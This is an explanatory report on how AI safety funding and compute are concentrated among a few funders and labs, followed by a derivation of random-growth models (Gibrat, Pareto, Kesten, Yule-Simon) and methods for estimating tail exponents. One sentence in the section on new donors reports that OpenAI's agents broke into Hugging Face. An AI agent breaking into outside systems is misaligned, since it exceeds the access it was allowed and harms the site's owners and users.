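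The figures for 2026 combine forecasts and commitments. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in all of 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, but many of its grants last several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three. If a typical grant lasts two years and recipients spend it evenly, they would spend about $700 million of Coefficient's money in 2026, which is half of that year's commitments plus half of the previous year's.

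Longview's forecast comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would give $350 million in 2026, but the current version forecasts $200 million. The table's $40 million forecast for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is based on private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million.

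Even a fund that publishes every grant may not pay the full amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants, but $9.7 million of this is matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The total also includes money for other causes, such as $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works to keep people from ordering dangerous DNA sequences.

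Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. These overlaps come to less than 1 per cent of the expected total for 2026, even if all of BlueDot's grant money came from Coefficient. Longview may also advise donors who give through other funds in the table, but most of its donors are private, so nobody can check this.

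### Funds and the donors behind them

A fund can distribute someone else's money, much as a lab can use chips it doesn't own. Counting by donor raises Moskovitz's share in one way and lowers it in another.

Moskovitz gives through other funds as well as Coefficient. He supplied $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied $34.10 million. When Lightcone Commons announced its first round, Moskovitz was expected to contribute about $5 million and Tallinn $10 million. The round then grew to about $45 million, and Lightcone no longer publishes what each of them gave. If all of Coefficient's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, these contributions would raise the couple's share of expected giving in 2026 from 54 per cent to 56–57 per cent. The upper figure assumes that Moskovitz gave all the money in the Lightcone round beyond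 the contributions originally planned.

But other donors also give through Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they supplied more than $200 million in 2025, out of just over $1 billion for all causes, including global health. The letter doesn't give a figure for AI. If other donors also supplied a fifth of the AI money, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 58 per cent of the listed safety money in 2025, not 72 per cent. With the same proportion in 2026, their share would be about 45 per cent, including what Moskovitz gives through other funds. The index by donor would then be between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on how many donors give through Longview and the pooled funds.

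The donor's share of the money is how much the field would lose if one couple stopped giving, while the fund's share is how much passes through one set of evaluators. When Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, other people help choose the projects.

### One grant of $160 million and 1,276 small ones

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on mathematical and experimental evidence that AI systems will behave as intended. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as certain and $52 million as dependent on hiring and on how much compute the group needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from others later.

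BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totalling $9.15 million. The single grant to Resolution was over 17 times that amount. BlueDot made 1,181 of its grants through a quick programme for projects and events, at an average of about $3,000. The other 95 helped people move into safety or biosecurity work and averaged about $59,000. Resolution's grant was larger partly because Resolution has to employ a whole research staff, while a BlueDot grant may cover one person's expenses for a few weeks.

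Large grants are becoming more common. Coefficient says most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million came in 2026. Its public database lists 189 grants from its AI fund in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. Adding the Resolution and Redwood grants, which the database leaves out, raises the 2026 average to about $6 million. Kairos, which runs programmes that bring people into AI safety, reports another Coefficient grant of $50 million for two years.

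Funding for small grants has been erratic. The Long-Term Future Fund gave individuals and new groups $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. BlueDot's programmes grew just as the Long-Term Future Fund's money disappeared. Demand for small grants exceeded supply at one new funder, grantmaking.ai, which received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026 and funded 33 of them.

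### Safety grants and a lab's compute bill

Listed philanthropic funding for safety research totalled $566 million in 2025, or 3.5 per cent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing that year. The expected total for 2026 is $1.85 billion, or 3.7 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute. The ratio would hardly change because both amounts would more than triple.

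Manifund's grants database records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, from more than 800 funders. Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about a month at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Grants also have to cover salaries, rent and conferences, which the labs pay for separately. No funder reports what share of its grants pays for compute. As an illustration, if safety groups spent a fifth of the 2026 total on compute, they could run about 22,000 H100s for a year at $1.95 an hour each. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

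### Government institutes

Governments fund safety research through institutes with their own researchers and through grants to outsiders. The best-known institute is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies how to keep them under control. It began as a task force, for which the government set aside £100 million in 2023. An institute's budget isn't comparable with a foundation's grants, because most of it pays for the institute's own staff and tests.

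The institute's grants to others are much smaller. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since raised the total to £27 million, roughly $35 million. The first 60 recipients could have received at most £450,000 each on average. Some of the money comes from private backers, including Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a full breakdown of what each gave. Adding this project to the philanthropic total would count some of the same money twice.

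The United States funds university research through AI Forge, a programme run by two federal research agencies with help from the country's AI standards centre. It offers about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on topics such as understanding and controlling AI systems. There is no published total for government spending on AI safety research worldwide, so governments' share can't be compared with Coefficient's.

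### Compute for outside researchers

A safety group can rent chips, share a cluster or use a lab's models over the internet. Each gives access to different experiments.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opened a cluster of 256 A100s for outside researchers to use free. The cluster is equivalent to about 80 H100s, which is enough for many experiments on small models but less than a typical campus cluster has. The Alignment Project's first call for proposals offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. That would rent about 400 H100s for a year at $1.95 per GPU-hour, but considerably fewer at Amazon's list prices.

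Nvidia made a larger offer on 13 October 2026, committing compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, this is $50 million a year, which would pay for about 2,900 H100e at $1.95 an hour, or about 4,400 at the August 2025 price of $1.30. Even the higher figure is a quarter of a per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia set the value itself, so the actual capacity depends on its prices and on when it delivers the chips. It would still be a very large increase for outside researchers in one country.

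Resolution's grant shows how quickly a philanthropist can change one group's position. If Resolution spent all of the conditional $52 million on compute, it would pay for about 3,000 H100s for a year, as many as Nvidia's commitment might provide annually for a whole country's researchers. Resolution plans to use its compute for small and medium-sized experiments and for AI models that help with mathematical reasoning, and it has ruled out large training runs.

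Lab access programmes mostly give researchers credits to query a model. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 of credits per project. In September 2026, the AI training company Mercor announced a $5 million fund that can also pay for such queries by institutions in the United States and Britain. Credits are enough to test how a model answers questions or whether it can be tricked into dangerous behaviour. But researchers who want to study how the model works internally, or to retrain it, need its weights, the numbers set during training.

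Open-weight models let outside researchers study the internals of fairly recent systems, because the best open models lag the best closed ones by only a few months. Researchers still need chips to run them, and the largest open models probably don't fit in the memory of four A100s, the typical hardware for an academic project. Outsiders also can't use an open model to check whether a particular closed model is safe, such as one a lab is about to release.

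### What the labs give their own safety teams

OpenAI made the most specific public promise of compute for safety research. In July 2023 it announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

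The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was roughly 21,000 H100e, or 1.2 per cent of what it had two years later. If "secured" compute included chips on order, the pledge was larger. A pledge based on a lab's compute at one date becomes a smaller share of the total as the lab grows, so even a lab that kept such a promise would soon be giving safety a small fraction of its compute.

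None of the five frontier labs regularly reports how much compute or money its safety teams receive. The published figures for Anthropic and OpenAI divide compute between research and serving customers, with no separate category for safety. To report a figure for safety, a lab would also have to decide which work to count. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but a lab has to do this anyway before it can sell the model. A lab that included all such training could report a share many times larger than a lab that counted only research with no immediate use in a product.

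The labs' own safety teams could still easily have more compute than all outside safety researchers combined. If OpenAI used 1 per cent of its research compute for safety, a share invented for illustration, its safety researchers would have about 9,000 H100e, two to three times what Nvidia's commitment would provide for Britain. Without figures from the labs, nobody can say how safety compute is divided between them and outside groups, and a Herfindahl index for it would be meaningless.

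### Does one dominant funder narrow the field?

Critics of the field's reliance on Coefficient worry mainly about projects that its staff underrate. If one funder provides most of the money, its rejection can end a project that others would have supported. If three funders of similar size judged independently, and each rejected three in ten good projects, fewer than 3 per cent of good projects would be rejected by all three.

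Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can disagree widely. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators in three groups estimated how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn specified how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combined the estimates into grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, was to receive $1.6 million. A group of three evaluators accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and another group of six for $46,000. Some of the gap may come from the software, which puts a lower value on an applicant's next dollar once other evaluators have funded that applicant. But a fund with only the second group might have given the institute very little.

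A dominant funder can also change its priorities. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could suffer. That field had another source of funding in Macroscopic, which supports work on the welfare of AI systems, but Macroscopic's whole budget for 2025 was less than a tenth of Coefficient's AI giving. Safety groups also lost a large funder in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. The fund had promised them large sums that year.

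Defenders of a large funder can point to its speed and the size of the projects it can support. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. By contrast, the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had two donors and twelve evaluators, delayed decisions and caused what its organisers called "confusion and uncertainty". A group like Resolution would also have struggled to raise $160 million elsewhere, since only two of the other funders in the table expect to give that much in all of 2026.

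A large funder can also afford specialists. Manifund estimates that 75 of the roughly 140 people who work on AI safety grants at the listed funders are at Coefficient, or 54 per cent, the same as its share of the expected money. They don't all have to agree on a grant, which typically needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. But Coefficient's leaders set its priorities, so its staff are less independent of one another than 75 separate donors would be.

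Having more funders also increases the chance that one of them backs something harmful. If three funders each independently approved one harmful project in ten, 27 per cent of harmful projects would get approval from at least one of them. A poor experiment on a small model mostly wastes money, but a campaign that discredits the field, or research that makes dangerous systems easier to build, can do lasting damage. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but didn't give them a veto.

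Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, which is the best evidence that more funders would help. If that is right, some good projects are waiting for an evaluator, and another fund with its own staff could reach them even if its judgement were no better. A new donor who only gave Coefficient more money would help less. For most technical research, where a bad grant does little harm, this makes the case for more funders stronger than the case for relying on one.

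Several groups already raise money from more than one source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes 2025 commitments to the research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $919,000, including a $719,000 matching pledge. Matching pledges give recipients a reason to find other donors, but a group that relies on Coefficient for most of its budget would need much larger ones.

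New donors may not make the field more independent, because much of their money will probably come from AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. For example, Redwood, which depends on philanthropy, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

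The older donors also have ties to the labs, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Some funders try to limit the conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. But if more of the field's money came from AI fortunes, a fall in AI share prices could hit several funders at once. The Herfindahl index would not reflect this risk, because each funder is counted separately.

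## How does growth in proportion to size produce a few very large organisations?

Among safety funders, computing departments and owners of AI chips, a few members of each group hold most of the total. Random growth could produce this pattern in all three groups, even though they have little in common. If organisations grow or shrink by random percentages that don't depend on their size, a few will become very large even though none has any advantage over the rest. Economists call this assumption Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who set it out in a French book in 1931.

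Growth in proportion to size is a reasonable starting assumption for AI organisations, because one with twice the revenue of another can usually raise and spend about twice as much on new chips.

Suppose sixteen organisations start with 100 H100e each, and every year each one tosses a coin to determine whether its compute doubles or halves. After four years, the expected result is one organisation with 1,600 H100e, four with 400, six with 100, four with 25 and one with about 6. The luckiest has 41 per cent of the total, and the luckiest five have 82 per cent.

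If the coin toss instead adds or removes 25 H100e, the luckiest organisation ends up with 200 of the 1,600 H100e, or 12.5 per cent. Percentage changes lead to much more inequality because each gain builds on earlier gains, while each loss takes away less than the one before.

### From random factors to the lognormal distribution

Let S₀ be an organisation's starting size and F₁, F₂ and so on its growth factors in successive years, so that a factor of 1.3 means growth of 30 per cent. Its size after t years is

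Sₜ = S₀ × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₜ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Sₜ = ln S₀ + ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln Fₜ

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random amounts approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, almost regardless of how each amount is distributed. The logarithm of size is such a sum, so it is roughly normal, which makes size itself roughly lognormal. *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2019) gives Gibrat's own conditions: there are many shocks, their relative effect doesn't depend on size, and each is small compared with their combined effect.

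The variances of independent amounts add up. If σ is the standard deviation of ln F in one year, then

variance of ln Sₜ = variance of ln S₀ + σ²t

The average growth rate doesn't appear in this formula. If every organisation's compute triples, all shares stay the same, so rapid growth of the whole field doesn't concentrate compute by itself. Shares change only when organisations grow at different rates. The formula also doesn't require large organisations to have better prospects than small ones. At the start of each year, the largest and the smallest have the same chance of doubling.

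### Sixteen years of luck

To see how fast luck alone can concentrate compute, take a large population of organisations that start out identical, with σ = 0.5. In about two thirds of cases, an organisation's growth factor for the year then lies between 0.61 and 1.65 times the typical one. After t years, the standard deviation of log-size is s = 0.5 × √t. The share held by the largest fraction p of organisations and the Gini coefficient are

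top share = Φ(s − z)

G = 2Φ(s ÷ √2) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value the variable exceeds with probability p. For the top 10 per cent z is 1.28, and for the top 1 per cent it is 2.33. After four years s is 1, so the top 10 per cent hold Φ(−0.28), or 39 per cent, of the total.

| Years | s | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Gini | Median as share of mean |
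|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 22% | 3% | 0.28 | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 39% | 9% | 0.52 | 61% |
| 16 | 2 | 76% | 37% | 0.84 | 14% |
| 36 | 3 | 96% | 75% | 0.97 | 1% |

The organisations that grew fastest by chance would look skilled. After four years, those in the top tenth would have outgrown the typical one by about 55 per cent a year, and after sixteen years by about 25 per cent a year. The ranking would also look stable. The correlation between log-sizes in years 15 and 16 is √(15/16), or 0.97, because both include the same fifteen years of random growth. A long record of fast growth and a stable ranking at the top are therefore weak evidence that the leaders are better than the rest.

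### Why the spread has no limit

In this model the variance of log-size rises forever, so the distribution never settles down, as the economist Michał Kalecki objected in 1945. The last column of the table shows the median organisation falling further behind the mean. Relative to the mean, the log-size of a typical organisation drops by σ²/2 a year, or 0.125 in this example. This decline never stops, and in any finite population one organisation eventually holds nearly everything.

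Real populations often look more stable. Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, ranked 135 American metropolitan areas by their population in 1991 and found that they closely followed a Pareto tail, in which

probability that size exceeds x = k × x^(−α)

The constant k sets the scale, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly large sizes become rare. For the metropolitan areas α was close to 1, which means that there were about half as many places above any size as above half that size. A smaller α means more concentration. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the share held by the largest fraction p when the whole population follows such a law:

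top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

That paper gives exponents for the probability density, which are one higher than the α used here. With α = 2, the top 1 per cent hold 10 per cent of the total, and with α = 1.25 they hold 40 per cent. Their share approaches 100 per cent as α falls towards 1, and at or below 1 the distribution has no finite mean.

Small additions to Gibrat's process can turn the ever-widening lognormal distribution into one with a stable Pareto tail. In *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, Mitzenmacher traces the debate over whether a lognormal or a Pareto distribution fits better through economics, biology and computer science. He suggests the debate keeps returning because such similar processes produce both.

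### A floor under the smallest

One possible addition is a minimum size. Mitzenmacher illustrates it with a model of incomes by the economist David Champernowne, which works equally well for organisations. Organisations belong to size classes, with those in each class twice as large as those in the class below. In each period an organisation moves up one class with probability 1/3 and down one with probability 2/3, except that those in the bottom class can't fall further. Above the bottom class, expected size doesn't change, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

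Once the distribution has settled, the number of organisations moving up from one class to the next must equal the number moving back down. A third of the lower class moves up and two thirds of the higher class moves down, so each class has half as many members as the class below. The number of organisations therefore halves each time size doubles, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1. Without the floor, the same moves would produce a lognormal distribution that keeps spreading.

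Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, explain the mechanism with an analogy from physics. Log-size behaves like a particle that a constant force pulls towards a floor while random collisions knock it about. Air under gravity is similar, and its density falls exponentially with height. A distribution that falls exponentially in the logarithm of size falls as a power of size itself. The exponent depends on how strong the pull is compared with the collisions:

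α = 2|m| ÷ σ²

Here m is the average yearly change in log-size, measured relative to the mean organisation, and it must be negative.

Sornette and Cont's version of this approximation lacks the factor of 2, and *A classification of the natural and social distributions Part 2*, a survey by Benguigui and Marinov (2016), repeats the error. An example in both papers shows that the factor of 2 is needed. If the growth factor is equally likely to take any value between 0.48 and 1.48, the exact exponent is 1.47. The formula gives 1.36 with the factor of 2 and 0.68 without it.

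Gabaix expresses the exponent through the ratio of the minimum size to the mean size:

α = 1 ÷ (1 − minimum ÷ mean)

Substituting this into the formula for the top share gives p^(minimum ÷ mean). The top 1 per cent hold 10 per cent of the total if the minimum is half the mean, 40 per cent if it is a fifth, and 63 per cent if it is a tenth. These results apply to very large populations. Benguigui and Marinov report that the ratio of minimum to mean has to be well above 1/ln N, where N is the number of organisations. For a thousand organisations that limit is 0.14, so the 63 per cent figure, which assumes a ratio of 0.1, would be unreliable.

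In AI research, the floor is the smallest amount of compute a group can work with. A university provides such a floor if it always replaces a group's only GPU server. But the floor has to rise with the mean to have this effect. If the world's compute triples in a year, a group that still has the same server falls to a third of its former size relative to the mean. If the floor stays fixed as the mean grows, its ratio to the mean shrinks towards zero and concentration rises.

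The model suits companies less well, because a company that falls below a viable size usually closes. Saichev, Malevergne and Sornette (2008), in *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions*, raise the same objection to Gabaix's floor and prefer a model in which companies close and new ones form.

### A baseline income

An organisation can also receive a small amount each year that doesn't depend on its size:

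Sₜ₊₁ = A × Sₜ + B

A is a random growth factor and B is the baseline amount. The mathematician Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that, under mild conditions, sizes in this process settle into a distribution with a Pareto tail if ln A is negative on average. The exponent is the positive solution of

E[A^α] = 1

where E stands for the average over all possible values of A.

For a very large organisation, B is negligible, so next year's size is about A times this year's. Suppose the chance of exceeding a large size x this year is k × x^(−α). To exceed x next year, an organisation with growth factor A must now be larger than x/A, which has probability k × x^(−α) × A^α. Averaging over A gives this year's probability multiplied by E[A^α], so the tail keeps its shape only if E[A^α] is 1.

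If A is lognormal, the condition gives the same formula as the floor, α = 2|m|/σ², where m is now the average of ln A. With σ = 0.5 and m = −0.2, α is 1.6, and a typical organisation would shrink by 18 per cent a year without its baseline income. That income equals only about 7 per cent of the mean organisation's size, but without it every organisation would shrink towards zero.

Small research grants and free time on national supercomputers resemble B. B doesn't appear in the formula, so if funders doubled it for every group, all groups would eventually be twice as large but their shares would be the same as before. Small groups would gain share at first, and in this example that gain would take more than a decade to fade.

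Funders who want a lasting effect on shares would have to change A, for example by making funding steadier. If longer grants reduced σ from 0.5 to 0.4 and left m at −0.2, α would rise from 1.6 to 2.5.

### Closures and replacements

Organisations also close, and new ones take their place. The effect is clearest without any luck in growth. Suppose that every organisation grows at a constant rate μ, and that each faces the same risk η of closing in any year, whatever its size. Growing to x times the starting size takes (ln x)/μ years. The fraction that lasts so long is e^(−η(ln x)/μ), which equals x^(−η/μ), so the tail exponent is

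α = η ÷ μ

The number of survivors falls exponentially with age while their size rises exponentially, so their sizes follow a power law. Beare and Toda credit this result to a 1957 paper by Herman Wold and Peter Whittle.

Reed, in *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, adds random growth. Organisations of the same age have lognormal sizes, but a population of all ages is a mixture of many lognormals, some much wider than others. Its tail exponent is the positive solution of

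½σ²α² + mα − η = 0

In this model m is the average yearly change in log-size relative to the size at which new organisations start. Beare and Toda proved a more general version, in which the shocks don't have to follow a bell curve. If p is the probability of closing in a given year and A is the growth factor, then

(1 − p) × E[A^α] = 1

This is Kesten's condition with an allowance for the organisations that disappear.

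If typical organisations neither gain nor lose ground against newcomers, m is zero and the solution is α = √(2η)/σ. With σ = 0.5 and a yearly exit rate of 0.2, α is √0.4/0.5, or about 1.26. Reed's full distribution also has a power law among the smallest organisations, so the simple formula for the top share is slightly off. The exact formula for m = 0, which holds for any p up to one half, is

top share = (α + 1) ÷ (2α) × (2p)^(1 − 1/α)

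For the top 1 per cent this gives roughly 39 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the exit rate.

| Yearly exit rate | Average lifetime | α | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 years | 1.79 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 years | 1.55 | 21% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 1.26 | 39% | 64% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | 1.10 | 68% | 83% |
| 0.125 | 8 years | 1.00 | no stable value | no stable value |

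More closures mean less concentration, because fewer organisations live long enough to become very large. Reed remarks at the end of his paper that α falls when the exit rate rises, but his own equation and Beare and Toda's results imply the opposite.

The distribution stops settling once the exit rate falls to 0.125, because a surviving organisation's expected size grows by about 12.5 per cent a year. The median size doesn't grow, but the mean does because large gains outweigh large losses. When closures no longer outpace that growth, the total held by the oldest organisations keeps increasing. Saichev and colleagues call this boundary a balance condition, where growth and decline cancel out on average and α equals 1. They acknowledge that no economic law explains why the two should balance.

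Near the boundary, small differences in growth have large effects on concentration. If the typical organisation gains 5 per cent a year on newcomers and the exit rate is 0.2, α drops from 1.26 to 1.08, and the top 1 per cent of organisations end up with 72 per cent of the total instead of 39 per cent.

Both shares describe a final state that a young field may be far from reaching. In the 39 per cent case, the organisation holding a randomly chosen unit of compute is 13 years old on average, and in the 72 per cent case it is 40. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so the second distribution might take decades to emerge. Until then, very large organisations are rarer than the Pareto formula implies. Sornette and Cont found the same in their models, where the power law holds up to some size and the tail beyond it is lognormal.

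The share held by the top 1 per cent isn't enough to tell which process is at work either. It was 37 per cent after sixteen years of pure Gibrat growth and 39 per cent in the steady state with closures. The two distributions differed more among the very largest organisations, with the top 0.1 per cent holding 14 per cent under pure Gibrat growth and 24 per cent with closures. But this difference can't be measured in a population of a few hundred organisations, because 0.1 per cent of it is less than one organisation.

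For AI organisations, an exit can be a bankruptcy, a takeover or the loss of a sponsor. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund was close to what the model assumes, since the shock came from outside the fund. Such exits limit concentration because they can remove the largest organisations as well as the smallest. Beare and Toda's result still holds if new labs start at different sizes, provided that very large starts are rarer than the tail would imply.

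### New organisations and the pull of size

The last addition is a steady stream of new organisations that compete with existing ones for resources. The statistician Udny Yule used such a model in 1925 to explain why a few genera of flowering plants have so many species, and Herbert Simon generalised it in 1955. In a version for compute, chips arrive one at a time. With probability π, the next chip goes to a new organisation. Otherwise it goes to an existing one, with probability proportional to the number of chips that organisation already has. Network scientists call this preferential attachment.

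When the total number of chips rises by 1 per cent, an existing organisation grows on average by (1 − π) per cent. One that entered when the total was T₀ will therefore have about (T/T₀)^(1 − π) chips when the total reaches T. It exceeds size x only if it entered before the total reached T × x^(−1/(1 − π)). Since newcomers arrive at a constant rate per chip, the fraction that entered early enough is x^(−1/(1 − π)), and the exponent is

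α = 1 ÷ (1 − π)

If a fifth of new chips go to new organisations, α is 1.25 and the top 1 per cent of organisations end up with about 44 per cent of all chips. If half do, α is 2 and the top 1 per cent end up with about 14 per cent. In AI funding, π would be the share of new money that goes to organisations with no previous funding. This share directly affects the exponent, unlike the size of a baseline grant, so a funder that sets aside more of its budget for newcomers would reduce long-run concentration in this model.

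Gabaix points out two weaknesses in this model. It requires the number of organisations to grow faster than the existing organisations do, which may be realistic in a young field but hardly in a mature one. It also makes large organisations grow far too smoothly. An organisation with a hundred times as many chips as another receives a hundred times as many independent arrivals, so its percentage growth varies only a tenth as much. Gabaix considers this almost certainly wrong for firms and cities.

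Large organisations grow so smoothly in this model that early entrants nearly always stay ahead. It is very unlikely to produce a case like Anthropic's, which started six years after OpenAI and passed it in revenue. In Gibrat's process, the growth of large organisations is as volatile as that of small ones, so overtaking is much easier.

### Luck or lasting advantage?

In all the models so far, organisations of the same size have the same prospects. But some may have better researchers, cheaper chips or a stronger reputation, and these advantages can last for years. Lasting differences in growth rates also produce a few very large organisations, and do so faster than luck does.

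Suppose that each organisation has its own permanent growth rate and there are no yearly shocks. If these rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation d on the logarithmic scale, log-size has a standard deviation of d × t after t years. With d = 0.125, it reaches 2 after sixteen years, as in the example of pure luck. The distribution is again lognormal, and the top 10 per cent of organisations again hold 76 per cent of the total. An organisation one standard deviation above the average outgrows the typical one by only 13 per cent a year, whereas producing the same distribution by luck requires yearly shocks that multiply or divide size by up to 1.65.

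Sizes at a single date can't distinguish the two explanations, but a history of sizes might. Luck adds the same amount to the variance of log-size every year, while lasting differences add more each year than the year before. After four years, the top tenth hold 39 per cent of the total if luck is the cause, but only 22 per cent if lasting differences are. After sixteen years, lasting differences produce the larger share.

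If advantages last, growth in successive years should also be correlated, but the correlation can be very small. If both examples operate at once, each accounts for half the variance in log-size after sixteen years. But lasting differences make up only 6 per cent of the variance in growth in any one year, so the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.06. With a hundred organisations, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.1. A comparison of two years' growth could therefore miss a cause responsible for half of the inequality.

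In an example from Beare and Toda, every organisation grows by either 1 or 3 per cent a year, and organisations close at a rate of 0.04 a year. If each organisation alternates between the two growth rates, it grows by 2 per cent on average and α is 0.04/0.02 = 2. If each keeps the rate it started with, the fast growers dominate the tail and α falls to 0.04/0.03 = 4/3. Average growth is the same in both cases, but the share of the top 1 per cent rises from about 10 to about 28 per cent.

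Beare and Toda also compared the two explanations using the populations of about 1,700 Japanese municipalities between 1970 and 2010. The actual tail exponent was around 1.3. A fitted model in which each five-year growth rate was independent of the last implied an exponent of 8 or 9, far too high to explain the large cities. A model in which municipalities could remain in a phase of fast or slow growth came close to the actual figure.

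For firms, by contrast, Saichev and colleagues conclude that the largest owe their size more to random growth than to systematic returns. Many studies of firm sizes have found an exponent near 1, which in their model requires that random variation dominates the growth of the largest firms. That inference depends on the model being right, and Beare and Toda's example shows that lasting differences can also bring the exponent down towards 1. The Japanese evidence is stronger because it uses growth histories as well as final sizes, though towns may differ from AI labs in how long their advantages last.

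## Do the sizes and growth rates of AI organisations fit such a model?

If random proportional growth explains why a few AI organisations hold most of the compute and money, their sizes should follow a heavy-tailed distribution, either lognormal or Pareto. Neither the average nor the spread of their growth rates should depend on size. Economists have tested these predictions on thousands of ordinary firms. There is much less data on AI organisations, and the larger datasets cover papers, AI models and supercomputers, which are only indirect evidence about the organisations behind them.

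### Estimating a tail exponent

A Pareto tail usually starts only above some cutoff size c. To estimate its exponent, take the n organisations larger than c and compute

α = n ÷ (ln(x₁/c) + … + ln(xₙ/c))

In a Pareto tail the average of ln(x/c) is 1/α, so the reciprocal of the sample average gives an estimate of α. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend this method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), though they report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. The standard error is about α/√n. With 100 organisations and an estimate of 1.25, the 95 per cent interval for α runs from 1.0 to 1.5. The top 1 per cent hold 22 per cent of the total when α is 1.5 and nearly everything as α approaches 1, so 100 organisations are too few to show how concentrated such a population is.

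The estimate also depends on the cutoff, because setting it too low includes organisations that don't follow the Pareto law and setting it too high wastes data. Clauset and colleagues try every possible cutoff and choose the one where the fitted curve stays closest to the data. In a deliberately difficult test, this method needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well. If the cutoff is already known, about 50 are enough for a reasonable estimate of the exponent.

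The formula gives an exponent for any data, including data with no Pareto tail. To check the fit, researchers generate thousands of artificial samples from the fitted distribution and count how many fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the Pareto tail if 10% or fewer do. They then calculate whether the data would be more probable under another distribution, such as a lognormal.

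### Why a straight line proves little

Many older studies relied on a graph instead. If one plots the number of organisations above each size against size, with both axes logarithmic, a Pareto tail gives a straight line with slope −α. But other distributions can look almost as straight. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a Pareto, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above the same cutoff, all three graphs looked roughly straight.

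On logarithmic axes, the density of a wide lognormal curves very slowly. Its slope changes by ln 10 ÷ s² with each tenfold increase in size, where s is the standard deviation of log-size. When s = 2, as it was after the sixteen years of luck in the previous section, the slope changes by only 0.58.

Fitting a line to the graph can also give a badly wrong exponent. In one test with 10,000 artificial values and a true α of 1.5, a line fitted to a histogram gave an estimate of 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also reports wrong exponents from line fits to artificial data.

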